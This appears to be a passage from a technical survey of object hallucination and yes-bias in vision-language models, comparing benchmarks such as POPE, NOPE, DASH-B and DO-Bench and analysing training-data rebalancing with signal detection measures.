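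In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Spoken Queries under Diverse Acoustic Conditions*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) converted the RePOPE questions to speech and also tested them as text. On the adversarial version, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 94.0 with written questions, slightly above the 93.1 of InternVL2.5-78B, the best of Neuhaus and Hein's models there. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Gemini 1.5 Flash must have answered many identical questions differently on the random and adversarial versions. Its recall was 96.2% on the random version and 88.4% on the adversarial one, a gap too large to come from the few positive questions the two versions don't share.

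### Yes-rates of the later models

The 17 models come from 2024 and early 2025. Their average yes-rates across the three versions of POPE ranged from 40% to 58%. The highest rate on any single version was 64.8%, for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO on the adversarial questions. The original LLaVA had answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions, while its three LLaVA-NeXT successors averaged between 49% and 52% across all three versions. By 2025, models no longer answered yes to nearly everything on the standard version of POPE, as some had in 2023.

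Some newer models are biased towards answering no. The scores that *Revisit What You See* (2025) gives for the random version imply a yes-rate of 47% for InternVL3-8B but only 34% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for three objects labelled absent and no for 475 labelled present. Only 346 positive questions have wrong or ambiguous labels, so at least 129 of those no answers were real errors.

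The collapse can return when the input is unusual. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) placed the written instruction inside the image. The yes-rates of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP rose to 99%, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 84% to 55%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3% under the same change. In the speech tests, background noise had a similar but weaker effect on some models. When the noise was as loud as the voice, Gemma-3n's precision and recall on the adversarial version imply a yes-rate of about 79%. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted towards no, with an implied yes-rate of about 26%. A model that cannot make out the question may therefore default to either answer.

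Correcting the labels did not make POPE much harder. Many of the 17 models still recognize more than 90% of the present objects and reject more than 90% of the absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend using the corrected version alongside tests with harder questions about absent objects, such as DASH-B.

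## Harder tests of absent objects: NOPE and DASH-B

POPE covers only 80 common object categories, and each question offers a choice between yes and no. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) dropped the yes/no format in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark includes questions such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" about an image that has no spoon, and the correct answer is a word like "nowhere", "none" or "nobody". The question assumes there is a spoon, so a model has to reject that assumption to answer correctly.

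### Questions whose answer is "none"

Only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had answers of this kind, so Lovenia and colleagues had ChatGPT help write new ones:

1. ChatGPT received an image's caption and a list of its labelled objects, and listed further objects that the caption did not mention. Depending on the instruction, these were closely related to the scene, loosely related or unrelated.
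2. Each listed object went into a question template written by a person.
3. ChatGPT rephrased the result, to vary the wording.

Three annotators checked a sample of these questions and judged about 92% valid. When ChatGPT wrote each whole question in one step, only about half were valid, and some were about objects that the caption plainly mentioned.

The method produced 29,491 questions, about half of them for the test set. Lovenia and colleagues added 3,210 negative questions from older datasets and 18,150 questions with ordinary answers, then tested ten models. On NOPE's own questions, the best model, InstructBLIP, gave the expected word 5.1% of the time, and OpenFlamingo never did. With the older negative questions included, the best score was 9.5%, by GIT, a small model. On the ordinary questions, the models scored between 14% and 41%.

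These figures overstate the hallucination. The scoring requires an exact match, so "There is no spoon in the picture" counts as wrong, a limitation that Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge. When they accepted any negative word from their list, GIT's score rose from 9.5% to 17.9%, but full sentences still counted as wrong. A version of InstructBLIP with a different language model rejected more than half of the absent objects in every version of POPE. Some of the gap between NOPE and POPE may be real, because a question that assumes an object is present is harder to answer correctly than one that asks whether it is, but NOPE cannot show how much.

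A test made up of absent objects measures only the true negative rate. Under the looser scoring, a program that answered "nothing" to every question would get 100% on NOPE. It would get all the ordinary questions wrong, since "nothing" is never the right answer there. But those questions cover colours, text and much else besides the presence of objects, so the two scores can't be used together to calculate yes-bias or d′ (the signal detection measure of discrimination).

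Comparisons among the negative questions are more informative. The models fine-tuned on questions about images did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene, and about equally well on loosely related and unrelated objects. A general reluctance to answer "none" would lower all three scores, so this difference suggests that the models are influenced by what usually appears in such scenes, as do the results of POPE's adversarial version. The fine-tuned models also failed on questions about colour and location but did somewhat better on "how many" and "who". Lovenia and colleagues suggest that this is because "how many" and "who" questions have a narrower range of answers in the training data.

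### How DASH searches for images that draw a false yes

POPE and NOPE start from an image and choose an absent object to ask about. Augustin and colleagues turned this around in DASH, which starts from an object and searches billions of web images for pictures that do not contain it but still make a model answer yes. The search has four steps:

1. **Queries.** In one version, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often accompany the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. In the other, an image generator draws such a scene, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 steps. It raises the probability that the vision-language model answers yes, while keeping a separate object detector from finding the object. Without the detector, the optimiser could succeed by simply drawing the object.
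2. **Retrieval.** Each query retrieves similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a vast index of pictures from the web. An image stays in only if the model answers yes and the detector's confidence is no more than 10%.
3. **Similar images.** Each surviving image becomes a new query, and its neighbours go through the same two filters. An isolated mistake yields few survivors here, while a systematic one yields many.
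4. **Clustering.** The pipeline removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by visual similarity.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models for 380 objects and found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images. That averages about 17 clusters and 830 images for each combination of model and object. To check the detector, they hand-labelled ten images per object from PaliGemma's optimised searches. The object was present in 5.2% of them and its presence was unclear in 7.8%, so the large majority were real hallucinations.

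Some clusters follow familiar associations. For example, LLaVA-NeXT confirmed a fountain pen in pictures of handwriting. Others are hard to predict. PaliGemma confirmed a puck in pictures of stacked oranges, an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. It also confirmed ptarmigans in pictures of bare mountainsides, possibly because several American mountains are called Ptarmigan, although the pictures showed other mountains.

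A conventional benchmark would probably have missed these errors, even though apples and sausages are ordinary categories. Augustin and colleagues took a set of images that led to such errors and looked up the most similar pictures in COCO's training set (about 80,000 images) and in Objects365 (1.7 million). PaliGemma answered correctly for all of the similar pictures. All three models were more prone to these errors with rare objects than with common ones, and POPE contains hardly any rare objects.

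### Scores on DASH-B

DASH-B is a fixed benchmark drawn from these searches. It has 1,341 checked images without the object in question and 1,341 with it, covering 70 objects. (The paper gives the total as 2,642, but the project page gives the correct total, 2,682.) Its questions ask for a plain yes or no.

The table compares true negative rates (in percent) on POPE and DASH-B. The POPE rates are averages over its three versions, calculated from the accuracies and yes-rates that Neuhaus and Hein published for the original labels.

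| Model | True negative rate, POPE | True negative rate, DASH-B | Recall, DASH-B | Yes-rate, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 77.0 | 95.7 | 59 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 85.5 | 57.3 | 97.8 | 70 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 79.3 | 54.8 | 97.4 | 71 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.7 | 50.3 | 97.8 | 74 |
| Ovis2-8B | 95.0 | 44.8 | 98.0 | 77 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3 | 40.9 | 96.8 | 78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 86.8 | 37.0 | 93.4 | 78 |
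| Ovis2-4B | 94.3 | 31.0 | 98.6 | 84 |

PaliGemma2-3B wrongly confirmed fewer than 3% of the absent objects in POPE but 59% of those in DASH-B. Among the seven models with scores on both benchmarks, the two versions of InternVL2.5-26B have the lowest true negative rates on POPE and the highest on DASH-B. Errors in POPE's labels do not explain this reversal, because both models' rates barely change when the labels are corrected. A model's tendency to say yes on POPE therefore poorly predicts how it will answer about less common objects in unusual pictures.

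LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna has the most extreme result of the 18 models on the leaderboard. It rejected only 10.4% of the absent objects and recognized 96.9% of the present ones, for a yes-rate of 93%. Its yes-rate on POPE was close to 50%, so a model that looks balanced there can still answer yes to nearly every question when the images are chosen to trigger that answer.

### The effect of selecting images that fool models

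PaliGemma2-3B's true negative rate of 40.9% on DASH-B does not measure its performance on ordinary photographs, because every negative image first had to fool the model DASH was searching against. Augustin and colleagues then kept only images that also fooled Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, two models outside the search. By this rule, both would score 0% on the negative images, however well they did elsewhere. The images that do contain the object were not selected for difficulty in this way, so even a model with a neutral threshold would probably answer yes to more than half of DASH-B's questions, as all 18 models did.

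The selection also affects comparisons between models, since a model that shares training data or components with those used to build the benchmark is likely to share their errors. The three models DASH searched against are among the four with the lowest true negative rates. Each object has about 19 negative images, many of them similar, so a gap of two or three points between models is little evidence that one is better.

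The results do show that errors transfer between models. Fifteen of the 18 models had no part in the search or the filtering, yet they answered yes for between 23% and 73% of the absent objects. The filter inflates these figures, because an image that caused errors in three models is more likely than most to cause one in another. But it would not have this effect if the models' errors were unrelated. Models from different developers evidently learn some of the same false associations, perhaps because they train on similar images and captions from the web.

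Some of the better true negative rates come with more missed objects. The PaliGemma family shows this most clearly:

| Model | True negative rate | Recall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 26.4 | 97.7 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 40.9 | 96.8 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 48.0 | 91.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

PaliGemma2-10B rejected absent objects 22 percentage points more often than the original PaliGemma, but its d′ is no higher. The gain came from a less extreme decision threshold (c), which also lowered recall by six points. Similarly, LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion parameters had the second-highest true negative rate of all the models (60.2%) but the lowest recall (90.1%).

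Across all 18 models, however, the correlation between the two rates is only about −0.13. GPT-4o-mini rejected far more absent objects than any other model and still recognized 95.7% of the present ones, so it was better at telling present objects from absent ones.

### Newer open models

In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on DASH-B and on POPE with both versions of its labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

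| Model | DASH-B | POPE | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 86.4 | 92.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.3 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 58.0 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

InternVL3.5-14B has the highest accuracy on POPE and the lowest on DASH-B, where it also trails the older InternVL2.5-26B by more than 20 points. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model wrongly answers yes or wrongly answers no. But if InternVL3.5-14B recognized at least 90% of the present objects, as every model on the leaderboard did, it must have said that at least 78% of the absent objects were present. Differences of three points on POPE are too small to outweigh this result. Jayakumar and Thilak found that published F1 scores for a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ranged from 73.5 to 82.1 on the adversarial version of POPE.

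Extra detail makes a false statement harder to reject. Xiao and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B a series of increasingly detailed questions. The simplest asked about a single absent object, and the others added attributes and relations. Each question contained exactly one wrong detail, so the correct answer was always no. On one set of images, accuracy fell from about 80% for the simplest questions to about 20% for the most detailed, and on another from about 58% to 15%. A model that always answered no would have scored 100%, so for their main benchmark they used pairs of multiple-choice questions, one true and one false.

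Questions that assume an absent object is present, like NOPE's, also remain difficult. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL scored about 89 on POPE with either 8 or 32 billion parameters, but only about 58 on questions with a false premise. Bad labels are an unlikely cause, because a manual audit found 99.1% of the sampled absent-object labels valid. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B also struggled with ReactBench's questions about erased objects. It answered 48.0% of them correctly, far fewer than the older Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered both scores.

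### Odd objects and missing ones in the same scene

DASH-B makes only its negative questions hard. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made both positive and negative questions hard within a single scene. They generated 124 pictures of everyday settings, each containing an object that does not belong there, and edited out one that would normally be there. A model that relied on expectation would wrongly answer no about the odd object and yes about the missing one. Five annotators checked every image.

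Each scene has ten questions. Four ask about the odd object in the full picture and four about the missing one. In each set of four, one question is neutral and the other three put increasing pressure on the model. For the odd object, the user applies this pressure by claiming, before asking, to "suspect", "believe" or be "certain" that it is not there. The last two questions ask neutrally about the odd object again, one with the picture cropped to the object and its surroundings and the other with it cropped to the object alone.

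DO-Bench has two summary scores. PerceptionAbility is the share of odd objects that a model recognizes in the cropped pictures. PriorRobust starts at 100 and falls as the user's claims produce more errors:

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ × (A + B))

A is the average rate of denying the odd object over the four levels of pressure, and B is the average rate of confirming the missing object, with the two end levels given half weight. The next table gives the results in percent. The true negative rates are not in the paper but can be calculated from the accuracy and recall.

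| Model | Recall | True negative rate | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.5 | 38 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.5 | 98 | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60.1 | 85 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 96 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 92 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 81 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B was wrong more than half the time on both kinds of question, as one would expect of a model that mostly repeats the user's claim. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never confirmed a missing object but denied more than half of the odd ones, so it was heavily biased towards no. The three closed models did much better but made different errors. GPT-5.2 confirmed about 4% of the missing objects and denied about 20% of the odd ones, while Gemini 3 Flash confirmed about 19% and denied fewer than 8%.

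The closed models' true negative rates are less certain than the other models'. By design, 60% of DO-Bench's questions have the answer yes, but the published figures for these three models are consistent with each other only if the share was two thirds. Their scores may leave out some of the questions about absent objects.

The summary scores also need care, because PerceptionAbility counts only misses. A model that always answers yes would score 100 on it and 50 on PriorRobust. InstructBLIP-7B has a PerceptionAbility of 89.1, higher than GPT-5.2's, but a PriorRobust of only 8.4. Its apparent skill at recognizing cropped objects may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. DO-Bench can't test this, because it has no cropped pictures without the object.

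Most questions include a claim by the user, so the totals measure resistance to suggestion as much as object recognition. The pictures are mainly synthetic, although Wang and colleagues report the same trends in a smaller set built from 50 real photographs. Still, the gap between the closed models and the 2023 models is too large for these problems to explain. DO-Bench tested models from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

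## Training data with few no answers, and attempts to rebalance it

The most common explanation for yes-bias is that models learn it from their training questions. People who write questions about a picture usually ask about things they can see in it, and language models that write questions from captions do much the same. The right answer is therefore usually yes, so a model does well in training by answering yes whenever it is unsure. This explanation dates back to at least 2023, and *CAST* (2026) still cites it.

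### Questions about things people can see

The pattern is older than today's vision-language models. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studied yes/no questions people had written about clip-art scenes. Always answering yes scored 68.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit when annotators disagree. A program that used only the first four words of each question scored 75.1%. A neural network given the whole question but no image scored 78.9%, slightly below the best model that used the image (79.2%).

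People's reasons for asking a question often make the answer predictable. Answering yes to every question that began "is there a fire" scored 97.2%. The bias can also be towards no. Answering no to all 22 questions that began "are there leaves on" scored 98.2%, because people ask about leaves mainly when a tree has none.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem with photographs. Annotators had looked at each image while writing their questions, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures with a clock tower. For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering yes without looking at the image scored 87%.

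An even split of yes and no across a whole dataset does not solve this, because a model could still learn to answer yes to one form of question and no to another. In the same dataset, the answer was yes for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and no for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". This matters for POPE because almost every question in it begins "Is there a". Learning by question form would also fit the results for mPLUG-Owl, which answered yes to more than 90% of Pham and Schott's questions about objects but to fewer than half of those about colour, material and shape.

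### How the share of yes answers moves the threshold

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that yes is the correct answer to a share π of the training questions of some form. A model that learns the correct probabilities will then have this decision margin:

log p(yes) − log p(no) = log [p(evidence | present) ÷ p(evidence | absent)] + log [π ÷ (1 − π)]

The first term depends on the image. The second is a constant that stays the same on any test, including a balanced one. It is zero when π is 50%, 0.69 when π is two thirds and 3.9 when π is 98%. At 98%, the evidence has to favour absence by 49 to 1 before the model answers no. If none of the training questions has the answer no, nothing in training limits the constant.

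In signal detection terms, with two normal curves of equal width, the criterion becomes:

c = −log [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ d′

On the random version of POPE, the original LLaVA had a d′ of 1.54 and a criterion of −2.11. A model with that d′ would acquire that criterion if about 96% of its training questions had the answer yes. For MiniGPT-4, the corresponding figure is 56%. Given the percentages in the early datasets, 96% is plausible, so imbalanced training data could make a model answer yes to almost every question without any failure of perception. But the calculation doesn't establish that imbalance was the cause, since anything else that lowered the criterion as much would give the same numbers.

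### Balanced training before large language models

Both early teams built balanced datasets to make models use the image. Zhang and colleagues had workers change each clip-art scene just enough to reverse the answer, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. Goyal and colleagues built VQAv2, in which similar photographs have different answers to the same question. Each team then compared models trained on balanced and unbalanced data of about the same size. The table gives scores in percent.

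| Model | Test | Unbalanced training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' model | unbalanced | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | balanced | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | both scenes in a pair correct | 9.8 | 34.7 |
| MCB | balanced, yes/no questions | 70.4 | 74.9 |
| HieCoAtt | balanced, yes/no questions | 67.6 | 70.9 |

The paired result is the most persuasive, because a model cannot improve its score by simply answering yes more or less often overall. After balanced training, the model gave different and correct answers to the two scenes more than three times as often. But besides changing the ratio of answers, these datasets added pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite answers, which teach a model where to look. The improvement could come from either change.

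### LRV-Instruction and CIEM

The first attempts to rebalance the training data of vision-language models came soon after POPE. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, a set of more than 400,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 wrote them without access to the images, using captions and coordinates for about 21 regions of each image. The negative instructions mention absent objects, give existing objects the wrong attributes, or alter facts such as names and events. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

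Liu and colleagues fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl on this set instead of its LLaVA data. On MME, its accuracy rose from 62% to 69% on positive questions and from 55% to 78% on negative ones. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% to 58% on positive questions and from 54% to 68% on negative ones. A higher threshold for answering yes would, on its own, have lowered accuracy on the positive questions, so both models became better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The new data also covered more tasks than the old, which may account for part of the gain.

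Fine-tuning raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on the random version of POPE from 52% to 86%, but the fine-tuned model reached only 73% on the popular version and 65% on the adversarial version. Its accuracy and F1 on the adversarial version (0.65 and 0.73) imply that it still answered yes to about 80% of the questions and rejected only about a third of the absent objects. The size of the improvement on the adversarial version is uncertain because the baseline figures imply that the original model's recall was nearly 100% on the random version but about 71% on the adversarial one, even though both use the same positive questions.

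*CIEM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn COCO captions into questions with the answer yes and contrasting ones with the answer no. The contrasting questions are about things that look similar to those in the caption or often appear with them. People corrected the roughly 5% of test questions that had wrong answers, which left 37,193 questions with the answer yes and 35,748 with the answer no. The same procedure produced 1.5 million training questions for 110,000 other images, with an explanation added to each answer.

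They fine-tuned two versions of InstructBLIP on these questions, with and without the explanations, and on LLaVA's instruction data for comparison. The table gives recall and the true negative rate in percent, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Language model | Fine-tuning data | Recall | True negative rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | none | 93.4 | 66.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| | LLaVA data | 93.9 | 61.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
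| | new questions, short answers | 44.2 | 96.9 | 1.7 | +1.0 |
| | new questions, explanations | 87.9 | 84.7 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| T5-XL | none | 93.3 | 53.7 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| | LLaVA data | 93.8 | 52.2 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| | new questions, short answers | 86.5 | 77.4 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| | new questions, explanations | 91.8 | 74.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 |

With explanations, both versions discriminated better and had a more neutral threshold. Without them, the Vicuna version went from a bias towards yes to a strong bias towards no, and it missed more than half of what was present. Its d′ was slightly lower than before training. So a question-generation procedure that produces nearly equal numbers of yes and no answers does not guarantee a neutral threshold.

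The gains may also be smaller on other questions, because the training and test questions came from the same kind of prompt. A model could learn to recognize the style of a contrasting question without using the image. Hu and colleagues did not report a test without images, which would have measured how much the model relied on style alone.

The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists such "negative data" as one of several ways to improve training sets, along with removing errors from existing data.

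### Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples

A small experiment by Liu and colleagues tests the explanation most directly. They trained a model on LRV-Instruction with different ratios of positive to negative examples, told it to answer yes or no, and measured its accuracy on their own test set. The table gives the results in percent, and the values for the negative instructions are approximate.

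| Training examples | Accuracy, positive instructions | Accuracy, negative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | close to 100 | below 10 |
| Two positive to one negative | 95 | 50–59 |
| Equal numbers | 92 | 80–89 |
| One positive to two negative | 87 | 80–89 |
| Negative only | 10 | above 90 |

As expected, the first and last rows show that a model trained on a single answer mostly gives that answer. In the middle rows, going from two positive instructions per negative one to equal numbers greatly improved accuracy on negative instructions and lowered it on positive ones by only three points. d′ also rose from at most 1.9 to at least 2.2, so the model became better at telling the two kinds of instruction apart as well as more cautious. Adding still more negatives mainly lowered accuracy on the positive instructions.

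Liu and colleagues conclude that current models hallucinate because their training data lacks negative instructions. The experiment shows that the ratio of positive to negative instructions can produce a yes-bias and that changing the ratio can remove it, but not that the ratio produced the bias of the 2023 models, which had different training data.

### Whether imbalance explains the 2023 collapse

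Two results from these papers count against imbalance as a complete explanation. Liu and colleagues found no hard negative instructions in the instruction data of any of the five models they compared, yet MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP did not collapse on POPE as the other three did. The two groups must have differed in some other way, such as in the language model, the image encoder or the presence of ordinary yes/no questions in the data.

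Training InstructBLIP on LLaVA's instruction data lowered its true negative rate by 4.3 points in one version and 1.5 in the other. The drop should have been much larger if those data were enough to make a model answer yes to everything. But InstructBLIP had already trained on a wide range of datasets, which may have protected it, so the LLaVA data could still have caused LLaVA's own collapse.

*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* argues that the bias comes from the language model, because the yes-rate is high even without an image. But this result is also consistent with the bias coming from the training data, since fine-tuning on mostly positive questions can change what the language model answers when it has no image.

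Researchers now also use training imbalance to explain much narrower biases. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tested models on famous visual illusions and on copies altered so that the illusion no longer held. The models almost always answered that the illusion held, and their accuracy on the altered images was well below chance. The paper hypothesizes that training imbalance is the cause. If so, the imbalance is specific to illusions, and adding questions about absent objects would not correct it.

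### Fine-tuning on images that fooled the model

Some negative examples are more useful for training than others. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) emphasizes that hallucinations are specific to each model, which is a reason to choose training examples from a model's own errors. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma this way, using images from their DASH search for which the model had answered yes even though the object in question was absent.

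For each object, the training set in the DASH-B paper had 200 images without the object, with the answer no, and 400 images of the object, with the answer yes. It included a negative image only if Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL both answered no. Both models had wrongly answered yes on every negative image in the DASH-B benchmark, so those images were separate from the negative training images and harder.

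After further training, PaliGemma's accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0% and its true negative rate from 26.4% to 45.9%, although two thirds of the training answers were yes. The paper gives two different recall figures for the original model, and the choice of baseline affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to the model getting better at telling present objects from absent ones.

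| PaliGemma on DASH-B | True negative rate | Recall | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the fine-tuning results | 26.4 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Original, in the benchmark results | 26.4 | 97.7 | 62.0 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 45.9 | 90.0 | 68.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled d′ relative to the first baseline, but relative to the second it raised accuracy by only six points, all of which came from a higher threshold for answering "yes". Results on other images suggest that the model did get better at telling present objects from absent ones. Average recall on ImageNet, COCO and Objects365 rose from 81.1% to 85.1%, and accuracy on AMBER's existence questions rose from 93.2% to 95.4%, so the model did not simply start answering "no" more often.

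The choice of positive images also mattered. In an earlier run, all of them came from the web and showed the object prominently. The fine-tuned model missed many of the small objects in Objects365, where recall fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. When Augustin and colleagues replaced the web images for those objects with pictures from Objects365, recall rose to 73.0%. But the model also rejected fewer absent objects in groups of images held back from training, 57.6% instead of 77.7%.

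Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere, from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE and from an average of 70.4% to 69.5% on two general question-answering tests. Because POPE's labels contain errors, the 0.8-point drop there is weak evidence of a change in perception.

### Gains tied to the wording of the question

Before this fine-tuning, PaliGemma had already learned to answer questions about objects from the prompt "Is *object* in the image?" Augustin and colleagues tested whether that training carried over to other wordings. They repeated the question in eleven ways on the images that DASH had found for each of three models. None of the images contained the object, so every yes was wrong. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for four of the wordings, averaged over the two versions of the DASH search.

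| Wording | PaliGemma | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a … be seen in the image? | 87 | 90 | 83 |
| Is there a … in this image? | 68 | 79 | 83 |
| Is … visible in the image? | 43 | 81 | 66 |
| Is … in the image? | 31 | 89 | 70 |
| Average over all eleven | 71.6 | 82.3 | 78.9 |

PaliGemma answered yes to 31% of the questions when they were worded as in its training prompt, far below its average. Its training is the most likely reason, since LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answered yes to 89% of questions with the same wording. Much of the training's benefit disappeared when the question changed to "Can a … be seen in the image?"

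The test included only absent objects, so it cannot show whether PaliGemma was better at telling present objects from absent ones with the familiar prompt or just more likely to answer "no". Either way, a model trained on questions like POPE's may do better on POPE than on the same questions in a user's own words.

Wording also complicates the results of Liu and colleagues, the team behind VHExpansion. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 200 POPE questions, and separately on an expanded set of 4,000 that added negated questions, slightly altered images and rephrasings. Both runs included 4,000 ordinary training examples. Symmetric accuracy, the share of question pairs with both the original and its negation correct, was 0.180 before fine-tuning, 0.189 after training on the originals and 0.711 after training on the expanded set. (The paper's introduction attributes the 0.180 to the originals, but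 its results table gives 0.189.)

The comparison changes the number of examples, the wording and the images all at once, so it does not show which change helped. The test also included images altered to confuse the model, which explains why the starting score was so much lower than LLaVA-1.5's 0.468 on unaltered images. Practice with negation, the possible explanation raised earlier, would help most on POPE, where nearly all the negated questions have the same form. On VHTest, where the questions are more varied, the same training raised symmetric accuracy only from 0.206 to 0.225. Scores on MME fell slightly, from 1459 to 1434 for perception and from 335 to 324 for cognition.

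### Preference training and the shift towards no

Wadhawan and colleagues used pairs of responses instead of single correct answers. They took 30,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data and had GPT-4o introduce an error into each correct response while keeping its length and style. Because the original data contained mostly affirmative questions, they selected equal numbers of yes and no answers for the yes/no examples. They then trained with direct preference optimization, which minimizes

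loss = −log σ(α × (Δ − Δ₀))

Here Δ is the log-probability of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one, Δ₀ is the same difference for the model before training, α is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the correct response relative to the incorrect one.

They also fine-tuned the same models in the ordinary way on the correct responses alone, which makes it possible to separate the effect of balanced answers from that of the contrast. The table shows POPE scores and NaturalBench group accuracy, which is the share of groups with all four questions answered correctly.

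| Model | Training | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| | correct responses only | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| | preference pairs | 85.4 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | original | 86.0 | 14.9 |
| | correct responses only | 83.9 | 13.7 |
| | preference pairs | 86.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | original | 86.3 | 32.0 |
| | correct responses only | 82.8 | 23.8 |
| | preference pairs | 86.9 | 32.8 |

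Ordinary fine-tuning lowered every score, even though the yes/no answers were balanced. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect the models overfitted to a small dataset. Training on the same examples as pairs of right and wrong responses gave better results, so the gains came from contrasting the responses and not from the balance of answers alone.

Training on pairs also produced the shift towards no on NaturalBench described earlier, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the drop in yes answers to better perception and reasoning, and the higher group accuracy partly supports this. But yes is the correct answer to half of NaturalBench's yes/no questions, so better perception would bring the yes-rate closer to 50%. Only a higher threshold for answering yes, or a preference for the word "no", would push it below that.

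## Objects masked out of training images: what the model encodes and what it answers

If training teaches a model to expect certain objects, it may report them even after they have been removed from the picture. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, using photographs from the models' own training data. They named their benchmark POPEv2, and four of the five researchers had also worked on POPE.

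### The same photograph with and without an object

The team drew 500 photographs at random from COCO's 2017 training set, which developers commonly use to train vision-language models. In each photograph, they chose an object that filled between 5% and 25% of the picture and blacked out the rectangle around it. People then checked that the object was no longer visible. Both versions come with the question "Is there a … in the image?", and the correct answer is yes for the 500 originals and no for the 500 masked copies.

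One photograph shows a woman and a girl looking at a laptop. When the laptop was covered and InternVL2 was asked whether the image contained one, it still answered yes and added that the laptop was open and on a table.

The table gives some of the results in percent. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from these results. The d′ value measures discrimination, and a negative c means a preference for yes.

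| Model | Recall | True negative rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4 | 51.0 | 72.7 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 | 66.2 | 79.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0 | 65.2 | 76.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 | 77.8 | 87.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

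LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized 95.4% of the visible objects but rejected only 49.0% of the masked ones. It answered yes to 73% of the questions, a far higher share than on POPE.

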